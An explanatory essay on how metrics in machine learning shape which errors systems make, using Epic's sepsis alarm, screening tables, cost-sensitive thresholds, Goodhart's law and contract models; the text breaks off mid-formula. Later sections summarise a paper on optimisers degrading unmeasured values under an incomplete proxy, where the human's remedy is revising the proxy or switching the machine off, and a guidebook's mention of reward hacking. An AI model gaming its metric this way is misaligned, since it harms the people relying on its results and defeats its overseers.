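# How the choice of metric links the designers and users of machine-learning systems and shapes the risks users bear

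## Metrics, the people who depend on them, and attitudes to risk

In machine learning, a metric is a rule that scores a system's behaviour on a set of cases. Examples include the share of X-rays a program sorts correctly and the average error of a program's price forecasts. Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, so nobody can judge their quality by reading the code. Engineers compare scores to choose between versions, and buyers compare the scores that sellers report. The choice of metric therefore considerably affects which mistakes a finished system makes, and those mistakes often fall on people who did not choose the metric.

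### A hospital takes on a sepsis alarm

Sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection that leads to organ dysfunction, is a leading cause of death among hospital patients in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, offers a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic released the first version in 2018 and a rebuilt one in 2022. By Epic's own count, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals between them were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

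Epic is the designer here, the organisation that builds and trains the system. The hospital's management is the acquirer, which specifies, buys or approves it. The doctors and nurses who respond to the alerts are the users. The patient is the affected person, who bears the consequences of the system's errors without choosing or operating it. These roles can overlap. At all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the model was trained further on the site's past patients before use, which made the local records part of the design.

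Sometimes the acquirer is far removed from many of the clinicians who will use the system. In 2023 the National Health Service in England began funding regional imaging networks to buy AI tools for reading chest scans. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed ten of these networks. In each network a panel wrote the specification and scored the tenders, and every hospital trust then had to use the winning tool. Radiologists and radiographers sat on the panels, so some future users took part in the choice. Others had preferred a supplier they already knew but had to accept the panel's decision.

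Nurses, patients and managers have different concerns about a sepsis alarm. A nurse notices false alarms because each one sends her to a bedside, but she doesn't notice a missed case at the time because it produces no alert. For a patient with sepsis, the error that matters is being missed. Managers are concerned with the hospital's sepsis rate, because federal agencies judge hospitals on it.

### Goal, proxy and metric

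The goal is the outcome people care about, here that patients with sepsis get treatment in time. A designer cannot train a program on that outcome directly. Training needs a label for each past patient, sepsis or no sepsis, and the label has to come from something on record. A measurable quantity used in place of the goal is called a proxy.

For its first model, Epic defined sepsis as the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, a physician who led an evaluation of the model, objected in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that this teaches a program to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. Clinicians miss some cases. His team used a definition closer to the one that federal agencies use, and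 excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. The model's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was 63%, compared with the 76–83% that Epic had reported. Singh did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis, but he thought its proxy for sepsis was the wrong one for hospitals and patients.

*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2025) traces many failures of predictive models to the choice of a measurable stand-in for an abstract concept. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives an example. Researchers looked for the items in medical records that best predicted a stroke, and near the top they found accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which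 makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records identified strokes by billing codes, which appear only when a person has access to care, goes to a doctor and gets the right tests. As a result, the model had largely learned to spot people who use a lot of health care.

Even a better proxy is imperfect. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues used a clinical definition of sepsis that requires an order for cultures and at least two doses of antibiotics, so it excludes patients whose sepsis was never treated. The study also was not designed to measure whether the alarm saves lives.

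Once the labels exist, a metric scores the predictions against them. Nobody can inspect every prediction, so the metric summarizes them in one number or a few, and *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine-learning systems in materials science* (2025) points out that the choice of those numbers defines what gets measured. The same model can also score very differently depending on what counts as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* scored Epic's second model in two ways. With each hospital stay as one case, the AUC was 0.86, and 14.5% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis. With each individual score as a case, the AUC was 0.62 and only about 4% of alerts were right, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one.

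It helps to distinguish metrics from proxies, because a hospital can have a sensible metric on a bad proxy, as Singh thought Epic had, or a good proxy and a metric that rewards the wrong thing. Thomas and Uminsky use "proxy" more broadly when they say that "any metric is just a proxy for what you really care about". In a loose sense they are right, because a high score also stands in for the goal.

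### How training and selection use a metric

A fourth term, loss, belongs to training. The loss is the quantity that training lowers step by step. Epic's first model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each item in a patient's record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of sepsis. To train a model of this type, a computer can start with arbitrary weights and compare each probability with the label. A common way to score the comparison is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a patient had sepsis and the model gave it 80%, the loss is 0.22; if the model gave it 20%, the loss is 1.61. The computer averages this over all *n* training cases:

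average loss = (1/*n*) × Σ *L*(*yᵢ*, *f*(*xᵢ*; *θ*))

Here *yᵢ* is the label of patient *i*, *xᵢ* the patient's record, *θ* the weights, *f* the model's prediction and *L* the loss for one case. The computer then uses gradient descent: it works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the average loss, moves all the weights a little in the direction that does, and repeats.

According to lecture notes from the University of Cambridge, students are free to invent whatever loss suits the task, but gradient descent needs one that is differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly as the weights change. Many metrics don't change smoothly. The share of correct yes-or-no answers, for example, stays the same while a probability rises from 30% to 49%, then jumps when the probability crosses the cutoff. Where the metric is flat, gradient descent has no slope to follow. Designers therefore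 lower a smooth loss and hope that the metric improves too. Course slides from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute describe optimisation in machine learning as "indirect" for this reason.

A designer rarely trains just one model. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, describe the usual division of data into three sets. The designer fits the weights on the training set, compares candidates with different settings on the development set, and keeps the evaluation set back for the final score, because a score on data that influenced the design would be too optimistic. The designer compares the candidates by the metric. In scikit-learn, a software library for machine learning, a setting called "scoring" specifies the metric that the search tools use to pick the best candidate. If the designer leaves it blank, the tools use the model's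 default, so a metric the designer never chose can decide which candidate is selected.

A metric can shape a model during training, if it is smooth enough to serve as the loss, and afterwards, when the designer chooses among trained models. scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* recommends using the same function for both where the task allows it. Its example is an internet provider that has promised customers no interruption longer than a minute on at least 99% of days. The provider needs to predict the length that interruptions will stay under on 99% of days, and it can use a function called the pinball loss both to train the model and to score it. When the loss and the metric differ, the metric has less influence, because the designer can use it only to choose among the models that training produced.

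### The four outcomes of a yes-or-no prediction

A sepsis alarm has four possible outcomes. If a patient has sepsis, the alarm can sound (a hit) or stay quiet (a miss). If the patient does not, it can sound (a false alarm) or stay quiet (a correct rejection). *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles, Singh and colleagues, 2021) evaluated Epic's first model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these and raised alerts in 6,971 stays altogether, which means it had 843 hits, 6,128 false alarms and 29,775 correct rejections.

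| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 hits | 1,709 misses |
| No sepsis | 6,128 false alarms | 29,775 correct rejections |

Three common metrics come straight out of this table. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system got right, hits plus correct rejections over everything: 30,618 of 38,455, or 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that were hits: 843 of 6,971, or 12%. Recall is the share of real cases that the system caught: 843 of 2,552, or 33%. (Medical papers usually call precision "positive predictive value" and recall "sensitivity".)

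A program that never raised an alert would correctly classify all 35,903 stays without sepsis. Its accuracy would be 93%, well above that of Epic's model, but its recall would be zero. A designer who chose by accuracy would release this program. Choosing by recall alone would be no better, because a program that raised an alert for every patient would have perfect recall.

Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is close to what a nurse experiences. Recall, the share of cases the model catches, matters to a patient who has sepsis. Moving the threshold to improve one usually worsens the other, so in their 2026 study Wong and colleagues held recall fixed and measured precision. They set the second model's threshold at each site so that it caught 60% of cases, and precision ranged from 13% to 26%. Recall and precision were both better than the first model's, but at that setting the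 second model still misses four cases in ten and most of its alerts are false.

### Risk attitude, and two things it is not

Risk attitude, or risk preference, is how someone ranks options that have the same average outcome but a different spread of outcomes. Suppose a hospital must choose between two sepsis alarms for the coming year. Alarm A will miss exactly ten patients with sepsis, while Alarm B will miss either none or twenty, with equal probability. Both miss ten patients on average and raise the same number of false alarms. A manager who prefers A is risk-averse, and one who prefers B is risk-seeking. A manager who is indifferent between them because she cares only about the average is risk-neutral.

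People who build models face choices of this kind. *Subjectivity in Unsupervised Machine Learning Model Selection* (2023) asked 33 people with some experience of machine learning to choose between models, and told them which had the best average result, which was the most consistent and which had the best worst case. When one model was best on two of the three criteria, most participants chose it. When a different model was best on each criterion, they disagreed much more, and ten of the 33 said they would want to know more about the context. The group was small and its members did not use the models they chose, but they saw the same scores and did not converge on the best average.

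Such choices reveal a person's attitude to risk only if we know what probabilities the person had in mind. A participant who takes the most consistent model may dislike uneven performance, or may believe that an uneven model will do worse on new data. In the hospital example, a risk-neutral manager who thinks alarm B has a 70% chance of its bad year will expect fourteen misses from it and choose A. A risk-averse colleague who accepts the even odds will also choose A.

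How bad users consider each type of error is separate from their attitude to risk. A manager may hold that one missed case is as bad as fifty false alarms. She will accept many alerts, and people will call her cautious, but she can still be risk-neutral if she picks the alarm with the lowest average cost. Ferrer and colleagues recommend this kind of metric, the expected cost, which assigns a cost to each type of error and averages over all cases. Accuracy is the special case in which a miss and a false alarm count equally. Epic responded to the 2021 evaluation by saying that a higher threshold with fewer false positives would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is a judgement about how much different errors matter to a particular group of users, and it doesn't establish whether they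 would prefer alarm A or alarm B.

### Three claims about metrics

With these terms in place it is possible to state three claims, which rest on very unequal evidence.

The metric shapes what the system does, and the silent sepsis alarm is a crude example. Ferrer and colleagues conclude that designers should choose the metric before they think about models or even data, because optimising the wrong one can produce a system that serves its users very poorly.

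Acquirers and designers also use the metric to communicate. An acquirer sets a target to tell the designer what to build, and a designer reports a score to tell the acquirer what to expect. This communication works poorly. A data scientist interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019) insisted that a project needs a specified evaluation metric to succeed, but also said that customers do not understand the performance measures. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) proposes getting around this problem by showing people pairs of systems, asking which they prefer, and inferring from the answers the metric they would want.

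The boldest claim is that optimising for a metric can change the risk preferences that led someone to choose it. For example, a hospital that fears missing sepsis might ask for high recall, then ask for something else after its nurses spend a year answering mostly false alerts. Parts of this account have support. Awasthi et al. (2024) observe that feedback from users after deployment can lead designers to prefer metrics they had not originally considered. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, where complaints might push its designers towards equal false-positive rates. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that the people responsible for a system may change their objectives as the system evolves under the model's influence. But a new objective does not necessarily mean a new attitude to risk. The nurses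 may have learned how rarely an alert is right, which changes their beliefs, or come to consider a wasted trip worse, which changes how they weigh errors. In either case, their attitude to variation in outcomes may be the same as before.

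## Why the metric decides which errors a system makes

Past a certain point, the designer of a sepsis alarm can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms. The right balance depends on how bad each error is, and it can be calculated once someone gives each error a numerical weight. The same calculation shows that a metric such as accuracy already assigns these weights, even if nobody chose them.

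### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a model gives a patient probability *p* of being ill. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a "false positive") and c_FN the cost of a miss (a "false negative"), and let correct decisions cost nothing. An alarm for this patient is false with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it costs (1 − *p*) × c_FP. Silence costs *p* × c_FN on average. Raising the alarm is therefore cheaper when

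(1 − *p*) × c_FP < *p* × c_FN

Collecting the terms in *p* on one side gives c_FP < *p* × (c_FP + c_FN), and so the rule is to raise the alarm when

*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version in which correct decisions can have costs too. Only the ratio of the costs matters, because doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. If *r* is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss, the threshold is 1/(1 + *r*). The manager who thinks one missed case is as bad as fifty false alarms should want an alert at 1/51, or about 2%. Nearly all the patients just above that threshold will turn out to be fine, which is consistent with her view of the costs.

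The ratio can differ from case to case. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Elkan values refusing a fraudulent payment at $20, since it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one at minus $20, since it annoys the customer. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, but a $50 payment only if the chance is above about 23%.

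Accuracy weights false positives and false negatives equally, so c_FP equals c_FN, *r* equals 1 and the threshold is 0.5. A bank that tuned its fraud detector for accuracy would approve a $1,000 payment with a 45% chance of being fraudulent. According to Elkan, standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy, so the classifiers they produce implicitly use the 0.5 threshold.

Other metrics weight the two kinds of error by other ratios. Balanced accuracy averages the share of ill patients classified correctly and the share of healthy patients classified correctly. If one patient in 100 is ill, an error on an ill patient lowers this average 99 times as much as an error on a healthy one, so *r* is 99. If one in ten is ill, *r* is 9. This ratio comes from how common the disease is, which need not reflect how bad it is to miss a case.

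Ferrer and colleagues recommend setting error weights separately for each application. They give the example of software that judges whether two recordings are of the same speaker. In forensic work, a false match may be much worse than a missed one, while someone searching an archive for a speaker may mind a missed match more. Although the task is the same, a designer who used one metric for both applications would serve at least one of the users badly.

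### A screening example

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, and can choose between two models. The table also includes a third option, a program that never raises an alarm.

| | Ill patients found | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 | 900 | 90.9% |
| Model B | 60 | 40 | 100 | 98.6% |
| No alarms | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.0% |

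Model B beats model A on accuracy by almost eight percentage points. If a miss is *r* times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm, measured in false alarms, is 900 + 10*r* for model A and 100 + 40*r* for model B. Switching from B to A finds 30 more ill patients and produces 800 more false alarms, or about 26.7 for each extra patient found, so the totals are equal when *r* ≈ 26.7. Despite its lower accuracy, A is the better choice for anyone who thinks a miss is worse than that.

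Whether 26.7 is a lot depends on what each error leads to. If a false alarm means a second blood test and a miss means an untreated cancer, many people would accept a much higher number. If every alarm leads to surgery, far fewer would. The four counts in the table don't include these consequences, so measuring the models more accurately cannot settle the question.

The program that never raises an alarm has the highest accuracy, as it did for sepsis, but it has the lowest total cost only when the cost ratio is below about 1.7. Model B has the lowest cost from there to 26.7, and model A from 26.7 to 900. Above 900, the clinic would do better to call back everybody without using a model. Balanced accuracy, which has a built-in cost ratio of 99, ranks model A (90.5%) above model B (79.5%).

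The 26.7 is also directly linked to the threshold rule. Suppose that model A flags everyone model B flags, plus 830 others, of whom 30 (3.6%) are ill. At a cost ratio of 26.7, the threshold 1/(1 + *r*) is also 3.6%. Choosing between the two models then means deciding whether people with a 3.6% chance of being ill should get an alarm.

A designer who compares dozens of candidates by accuracy will drop every model that resembles A, and the clinic may never learn that such a model existed. Training can have a similar effect. C4.5 is a widely used program that builds decision trees, which classify a case by a series of questions, and it prunes branches that don't seem to help. Elkan reports that when all classes but one were rare, C4.5 often pruned the tree to a single node that put every case in the common class. For a rare disease, that tree is equivalent to the program in the last row of the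 table.

### What happens to qualities the metric omits

Expected cost covers only the errors that somebody has listed and assigned a cost. It omits, for example, how much attention the nurses have left for other patients after answering 900 false alarms. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why an omitted quality will tend to get worse if it competes with the measured qualities for the same resources.

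In their model, the state of the world has *L* attributes that a person cares about, and more of each is better. A constraint limits which combinations are possible. The person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only *J* of these attributes, where *J* is less than *L*. The machine then raises the proxy step by step, as far as the constraint allows. The omitted attributes use up resources that could raise the proxy, so raising it can mean reducing them, even though nothing in the model makes the machine hostile to them.

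Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model requires the squares of the four values to add up to no more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

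The best possible outcome gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. The outcome with the highest proxy score gives revenue and engagement quality about 7.1 each and the other two attributes nothing, for a total of about 14.1. As the machine raises the proxy score, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy covers. A designer who checked only the first few rounds of improvement would therefore conclude that the proxy was working.

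The paper's main theorem concerns losses without a floor. Pick any level of utility *u*, however low. The theorem guarantees that utility will eventually fall to *u* or below if two conditions hold:

- For every level of utility, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good is compact. Loosely, this means that if the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than that level.
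- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far is enough depends on *u* and on the proxy.

The guarantee then covers every continuous proxy that leaves out at least one attribute and increases with each attribute it includes. It holds for any optimisation method that keeps pushing the proxy towards its highest possible value. Compactness is necessary as well as sufficient. If it fails at some level of utility, a machine can push some proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to at least that level.

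The paper gives a sufficient condition for compactness. Utility and the constraint must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and each additional unit of an attribute must use up at least some minimum amount of the constraint. The paper defines an attribute's sensitivity as the utility that a little more of it adds, divided by how much of the constraint that uses up. Sensitivity must never rise as the attribute grows, and must shrink towards zero. This is essentially diminishing returns, since each extra dollar of advertising revenue is worth less to the designers than the last but still takes up users' attention.

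These conditions limit what the theorem shows about any actual product. It describes a machine that optimises indefinitely, whereas a designer who trains a sepsis model once on old records stops at some point. If the omitted attributes can't fall very far, the loss is limited, as in the recommendation example, where 14.1 is bad but further optimisation can't make it worse. The paper also notes that a state with every omitted attribute at its minimum need not be bad. The theorem gives good reason to expect harm from continuing to optimise an incomplete metric, but no estimate of how much harm a particular metric will do.

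One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to make the machine leave the omitted attributes exactly as they were. Every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. They concede that this is hard to build, because the designer has to protect a large set of things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is for the person to check the state of the world regularly and either replace the proxy or switch the machine off. Checking is not enough by itself, because a machine that could destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy might do so before the first check. The only safe policy against such a machine is to switch it off at once. The paper therefore assumes an efficient machine, which reduces an omitted attribute only when that frees resources that increase the proxy. The person should build the proxy from the *J* attributes that are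 currently most sensitive, and choose again as the sensitivities change. Utility is then guaranteed to improve until the *J* + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, provided the machine changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. Combining the two remedies, with a somewhat different choice of attributes, leads to the best possible state.

Regular updating is hard for the person, who has to know which attributes matter most right now, including those the designers left out because they couldn't measure them. In the recommendation example, somebody would have to notice that community well-being had become scarce. The result is still useful to anyone who buys or runs such a system, because it is an argument for revising the metric on a schedule.

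### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In practice people react to metrics, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does not include these reactions. Social scientists noticed their consequences long before machine learning was common.

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank picked the measure of money that had followed national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference that year, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone tries to use it for control. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018) he describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation rather than deeper analysis. Most people know it in Marilyn Strathern's later wording: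 "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly observed that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, possibly including some that he hadn't committed. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, distinguishes Campbell's concern, that people exploit a metric, from Goodhart's, that a statistical relationship stops holding when the rules change.

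A metric can also fail without anybody exploiting it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) argues that over-optimisation goes wrong in several distinct ways. Manheim gives the example of basketball, where taller people tend to be better players, but among the very tallest people the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. A designer who picks the top scorer out of hundreds of candidate models is also selecting at the extreme. In another of Manheim's examples, people react to the metric. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so starts giving marks for questions. Students then ask more questions, some of which get in the way of learning.

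Thomas and Uminsky think Goodhart's law applies especially strongly to machine learning, because training a model means making a measure the target. Much of their evidence, though, comes from organisations run by people, and the best-documented case involves no machine learning. In the 2000s the English health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to bring in extra staff, kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures put the share of patients seen within four hours at 90%, but a survey of patients put it at 69%. The metric did not cover the patients whose operations were cancelled, and they were among those harmed by the effort to improve it.

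Thomas and Uminsky also discuss essay-grading software, which at least 22 US states used at the time. It focuses on features like sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and subject-verb agreement. Computer-generated gibberish gets good scores if it contains enough sophisticated words. The software also gave essays by students from mainland China higher scores than expert human graders did, possibly because the students had memorised chunks of text. These errors follow from the features the software measures. It overrates writing that has those features but lacks other qualities of a good essay, and it presumably underrates a good argument in short, plain sentences.

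They also discuss YouTube, which is closest to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example. Google used watch time as a measure of how happy viewers were with the videos. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, says this rewarded conspiracy theories, because viewers who came to believe that the rest of the media was lying kept watching YouTube. This is one insider's account, and it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

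### When the choice of metric matters little

The choice of metric matters less when one model is better than the others. Suppose a model C finds 90 of the 100 ill patients in the screening example with only 100 false alarms. It misses no more patients than A and raises no more false alarms than B, so it beats both at any cost ratio. Its accuracy, 98.9%, is also higher than theirs. A clinic choosing among the three would pick C under almost any sensible metric.

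This argument holds when one model has no more misses and no more false alarms than its rivals, and fewer of at least one. Higher precision and recall are not enough. A model with 80 hits and 120 false alarms beats B on precision (40% against 37.5%) and recall (80% against 60%), but it raises 20 more false alarms, so someone who minds false alarms more than misses would keep B. The advantage also has to extend to whatever else users care about, which the table may leave out. A win like C's usually settles whether to replace an old model with a new one, but somebody still has to decide how readily the new one should raise an alarm, which depends on how many false alarms they consider as bad as one miss.

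The other reply is that this decision can wait. Models A and B might be one model with two different thresholds, in which case the designer didn't need to know the clinic's cost ratio. Elkan recommends estimating probabilities from the data as they are, then applying the costs. For designers who don't yet know the costs, Ferrer and colleagues advise building a system that outputs probabilities and judging it by the log loss or the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0). They advise against the AUC even here, because it averages over all thresholds and the clinic will use only one.

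This reply is sound, but only under certain conditions.

The probabilities have to be right near the threshold that the clinic will use. For a manager with a threshold of 2%, the difference between a 1% and a 4% risk changes the decision, but the difference between 60% and 80% does not. Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each symptom as independent evidence, usually ranks patients in the right order but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. In that case, Elkan advises ignoring the formula and finding a threshold by trial on cases with known outcomes. Probabilities that were right at one hospital can also be wrong at another where the disease is more common. Elkan gives a formula that corrects for this if the patients differ in no other way.

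The model must also have learned something about the rare cases. *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a textbook chapter, warns that a model trained to minimise log loss on very uneven data may use almost none of its capacity on those cases, and then even a perfectly placed threshold works poorly. In the extreme case, C4.5's single-node tree gives every patient the same probability, so any threshold flags either everyone or no one, and the training itself has to account for the costs. The supplier also has to give the clinic the probabilities, or at least a threshold it can move.

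Even when all of this holds, moving a threshold only exchanges misses for false alarms, and the training labels define what counts as each. If the labels leave out the sepsis that clinicians missed, which was Singh's worry about Epic's first model, a lower threshold will produce more alerts without training the model to detect those patients. Raising the pass mark on the essay-grading software would fail more students without making the software better at detecting gibberish.

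## How acquirers and users tell designers what they want

A manager may think one missed case of sepsis is as bad as fifty false alarms. She is more likely to specify a metric and a target, such as 80% recall, than to state that ratio in the specification. The alarm's designer then has to guess how she weighs the two errors.

### Why the request takes the form of a number

The argument that a metric is a message has four premises.

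*Acquirers understand the consequences of errors but usually don't know how the model will perform.* A hospital knows what untreated sepsis does to a patient and how many false alarms its nurses will tolerate, but it usually doesn't know how fast precision falls as recall rises on its own records. The data scientist who said that customers don't understand performance measures was describing this gap.

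Designers can work out how many extra false alarms will come with each extra hit, but they can't tell from the data whether the hit is worth them. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that a learning algorithm's only guidance about desirable outputs is the function it optimises. It therefore tells testers to find out what that function was and whether it fits the trade-offs in the field.

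*Both sides must be able to check the requirement.* Otherwise the designer can't tell when the work is finished, and the acquirer has no grounds for refusing it. The guidebook warns against requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans". "Humans" could mean the best human or the average one, at their peak or on a typical day, and human performance also varies a great deal.

*A number is checkable.* If both sides accept a set of labelled cases, either can run the model on them and get the same recall.

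Together these premises explain why acquirers and designers settle on numerical requirements, but they don't show that the number conveys what the acquirer wants. If anything, they suggest that it doesn't, because the acquirer picks the number without knowing the model. For example, a hospital that asks for 95% recall may not know how many false alarms will come with it.

### Different wishes behind the same requirement

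In the screening example, model A found 90 of 100 ill patients and raised 900 false alarms. Suppose the supplier also has a model D, which finds 97 and raises 2,000. Both satisfy a requirement to find at least 85. D finds seven more patients but raises 1,100 more false alarms, or about 157 for each extra patient found. A clinic that thinks a miss is as bad as 30 false alarms should want A, and one that thinks it is as bad as 500 should want D. If both clinics write "at least 85% recall", the designer can't tell which model each clinic should want.

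Composite scores lose even more information. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either is low. A model that finds 90 of the 100 patients with 110 false alarms has an F1 of 0.6, and so does a model that finds 45 with five false alarms. Anyone who thinks a miss is worse than about 2.3 false alarms should prefer the model that finds 90. The Department of Defense notes that in most real missions, decision makers do care which of two models with the same F1 they get.

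The manager could avoid this loss by stating her cost ratio and asking for the lowest expected cost, but she may well not know the ratio.

### What happens when money depends on the number

A contract gives the designer a reason to care about the target, but it also gives the acquirer a reason to set a target that differs from what she needs. *Towards a Theory of Systems Engineering Processes* (Safarkhani, Bilionis and Panchal, 2019) shows this with a principal-agent model, the standard tool in economics for studying delegated work. The paper is about engineering projects such as satellites, but the model's structure also applies to machine learning.

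A principal, here the acquirer, delegates a task to an agent, here the designer. The principal sees the quality of the result but not the effort behind it. Quality is

*q* = *κe* + *σξ*

where *e* is the agent's effort on a scale from 0 to 1, *κ* is smaller for harder tasks, *σ* measures how uncertain the technology is, and *ξ* is random luck. Effort costs the agent *ce*². The agent receives a fixed sum for taking part, a further payment if *q* reaches a requirement *R*, and possibly a bonus for each unit of quality above *R*. Requirement-based pay leaves out the bonus. The agent chooses the effort that maximises its own expected utility. The principal anticipates this and chooses *R* and the payments to suit herself, subject to making the job worth taking.

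In the simulations the principal really needs a quality of 1. Safarkhani and colleagues find that:

- When the task is harder or the agent's effort is more expensive, the principal should lower *R* and pay more for reaching it. (The paper's abstract says that harder tasks raise *R*, but its results and conclusion both say the reverse.)
- When the outcome is more uncertain, she should raise *R*, as a hedge against failure, and also pay more.
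- *R* was above 1 in every case they simulated, although the same group had earlier found situations where the best *R* is below the true need.
- When extra quality is valuable to her, she should offer the bonus at almost exactly the rate at which she values it, and pay less for merely reaching *R*.

They also simulated a principal who doesn't know whether the agent's cost of effort is low or high. She offered every agent the contract designed for the high-cost agent, which paid 0.29 for a quality of at least 1.06, and the low-cost agent kept the difference between that payment and its own cost.

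The model allows both sides to be either risk-neutral or risk-averse, but all the simulations pair a risk-neutral principal with a risk-averse agent, the designer. A risk-averse designer would presumably want more money than a risk-neutral one to accept pay that depends partly on luck, but the simulations can't show how much more because none includes a risk-neutral designer.

The main lesson for metrics is that the number in the contract may differ from what the acquirer needs, even if she is perfectly rational and knows her needs exactly. A designer who takes "1.06" to be her actual need will misread it, because part of the figure is insurance. Requirement-based pay also gives the designer no reason to improve on the target except as a margin against bad luck. A bonus solves that problem in a model where quality is a single quantity. But an alarm can both miss events and raise false alerts,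 so a bonus for recall alone would pay the designer to lower the threshold and send the wards many more false alerts.

The contract also has to secure the access needed to check a system's reported performance. According to a Department of Defense guidebook, evaluators need to see the data behind a model, but contractors may regard that data as intellectual property, especially if they generated it artificially. The guidebook suggests that buyers might invite bids with different levels of data sharing, to weigh the price of access against the cost of the extra testing needed without it. The department also expects requirements to change during development. Once testers know a system's performance in more detail, a programme might accept a shortfall on one requirement in return for exceeding another, if the mission would still succeed. A contract that pays only for reaching each target doesn't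 allow that trade-off.

### What the Defense Department asks of its testers

The guidebook, published in February 2025, is written for government test teams, who belong to neither the supplier nor the fighting units. Much of its advice on metrics amounts to making these teams responsible for checking that the message got through. Its list of questions includes:

- Are a classifier's accuracy, precision and recall consistent with its mission?
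- If a model predicts a quantity, did its training strike an appropriate balance between average and worst-case performance?
- Did the system's users take part in defining the metrics for the system as a whole?
- Are there metrics for deciding when a model in service needs retraining?

The guidebook also says testers should verify that both the function used for training and the metrics used for assessment reflect the relative importance of precision and recall to the "warfighter". It says this will generally require talking to warfighters, and adds that a wrong metric can do more harm than no metric.

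The guidebook recommends involving testers early, because a mismatch is cheaper to fix before the design has matured. It identifies three areas for early testing. The first is how the forces will use the system, which may change as the design does. The second is the gap between typical and extreme behaviour, since improving the average can make the extremes worse. The third is reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The guidebook compares this to an office that rewards workers for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy forms. It offers no evidence on how many programmes follow this advice or whether their systems turn out better.

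### Inferring the metric from choices

In metric elicitation, people repeatedly choose between two classifiers, which is easier than stating how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* describes the method and its mathematics.

If the person cares only about how often the system makes each kind of error, then a classifier is, for her purposes, just its confusion matrix: the table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The proportion of ill people is fixed, so the share of hits determines the share of misses, and the share of correct rejections determines the share of false alarms. Two numbers are therefore enough. In the simplest case her metric is a weighted sum of them:

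score = (1 − *t*) × hits + *t* × correct rejections

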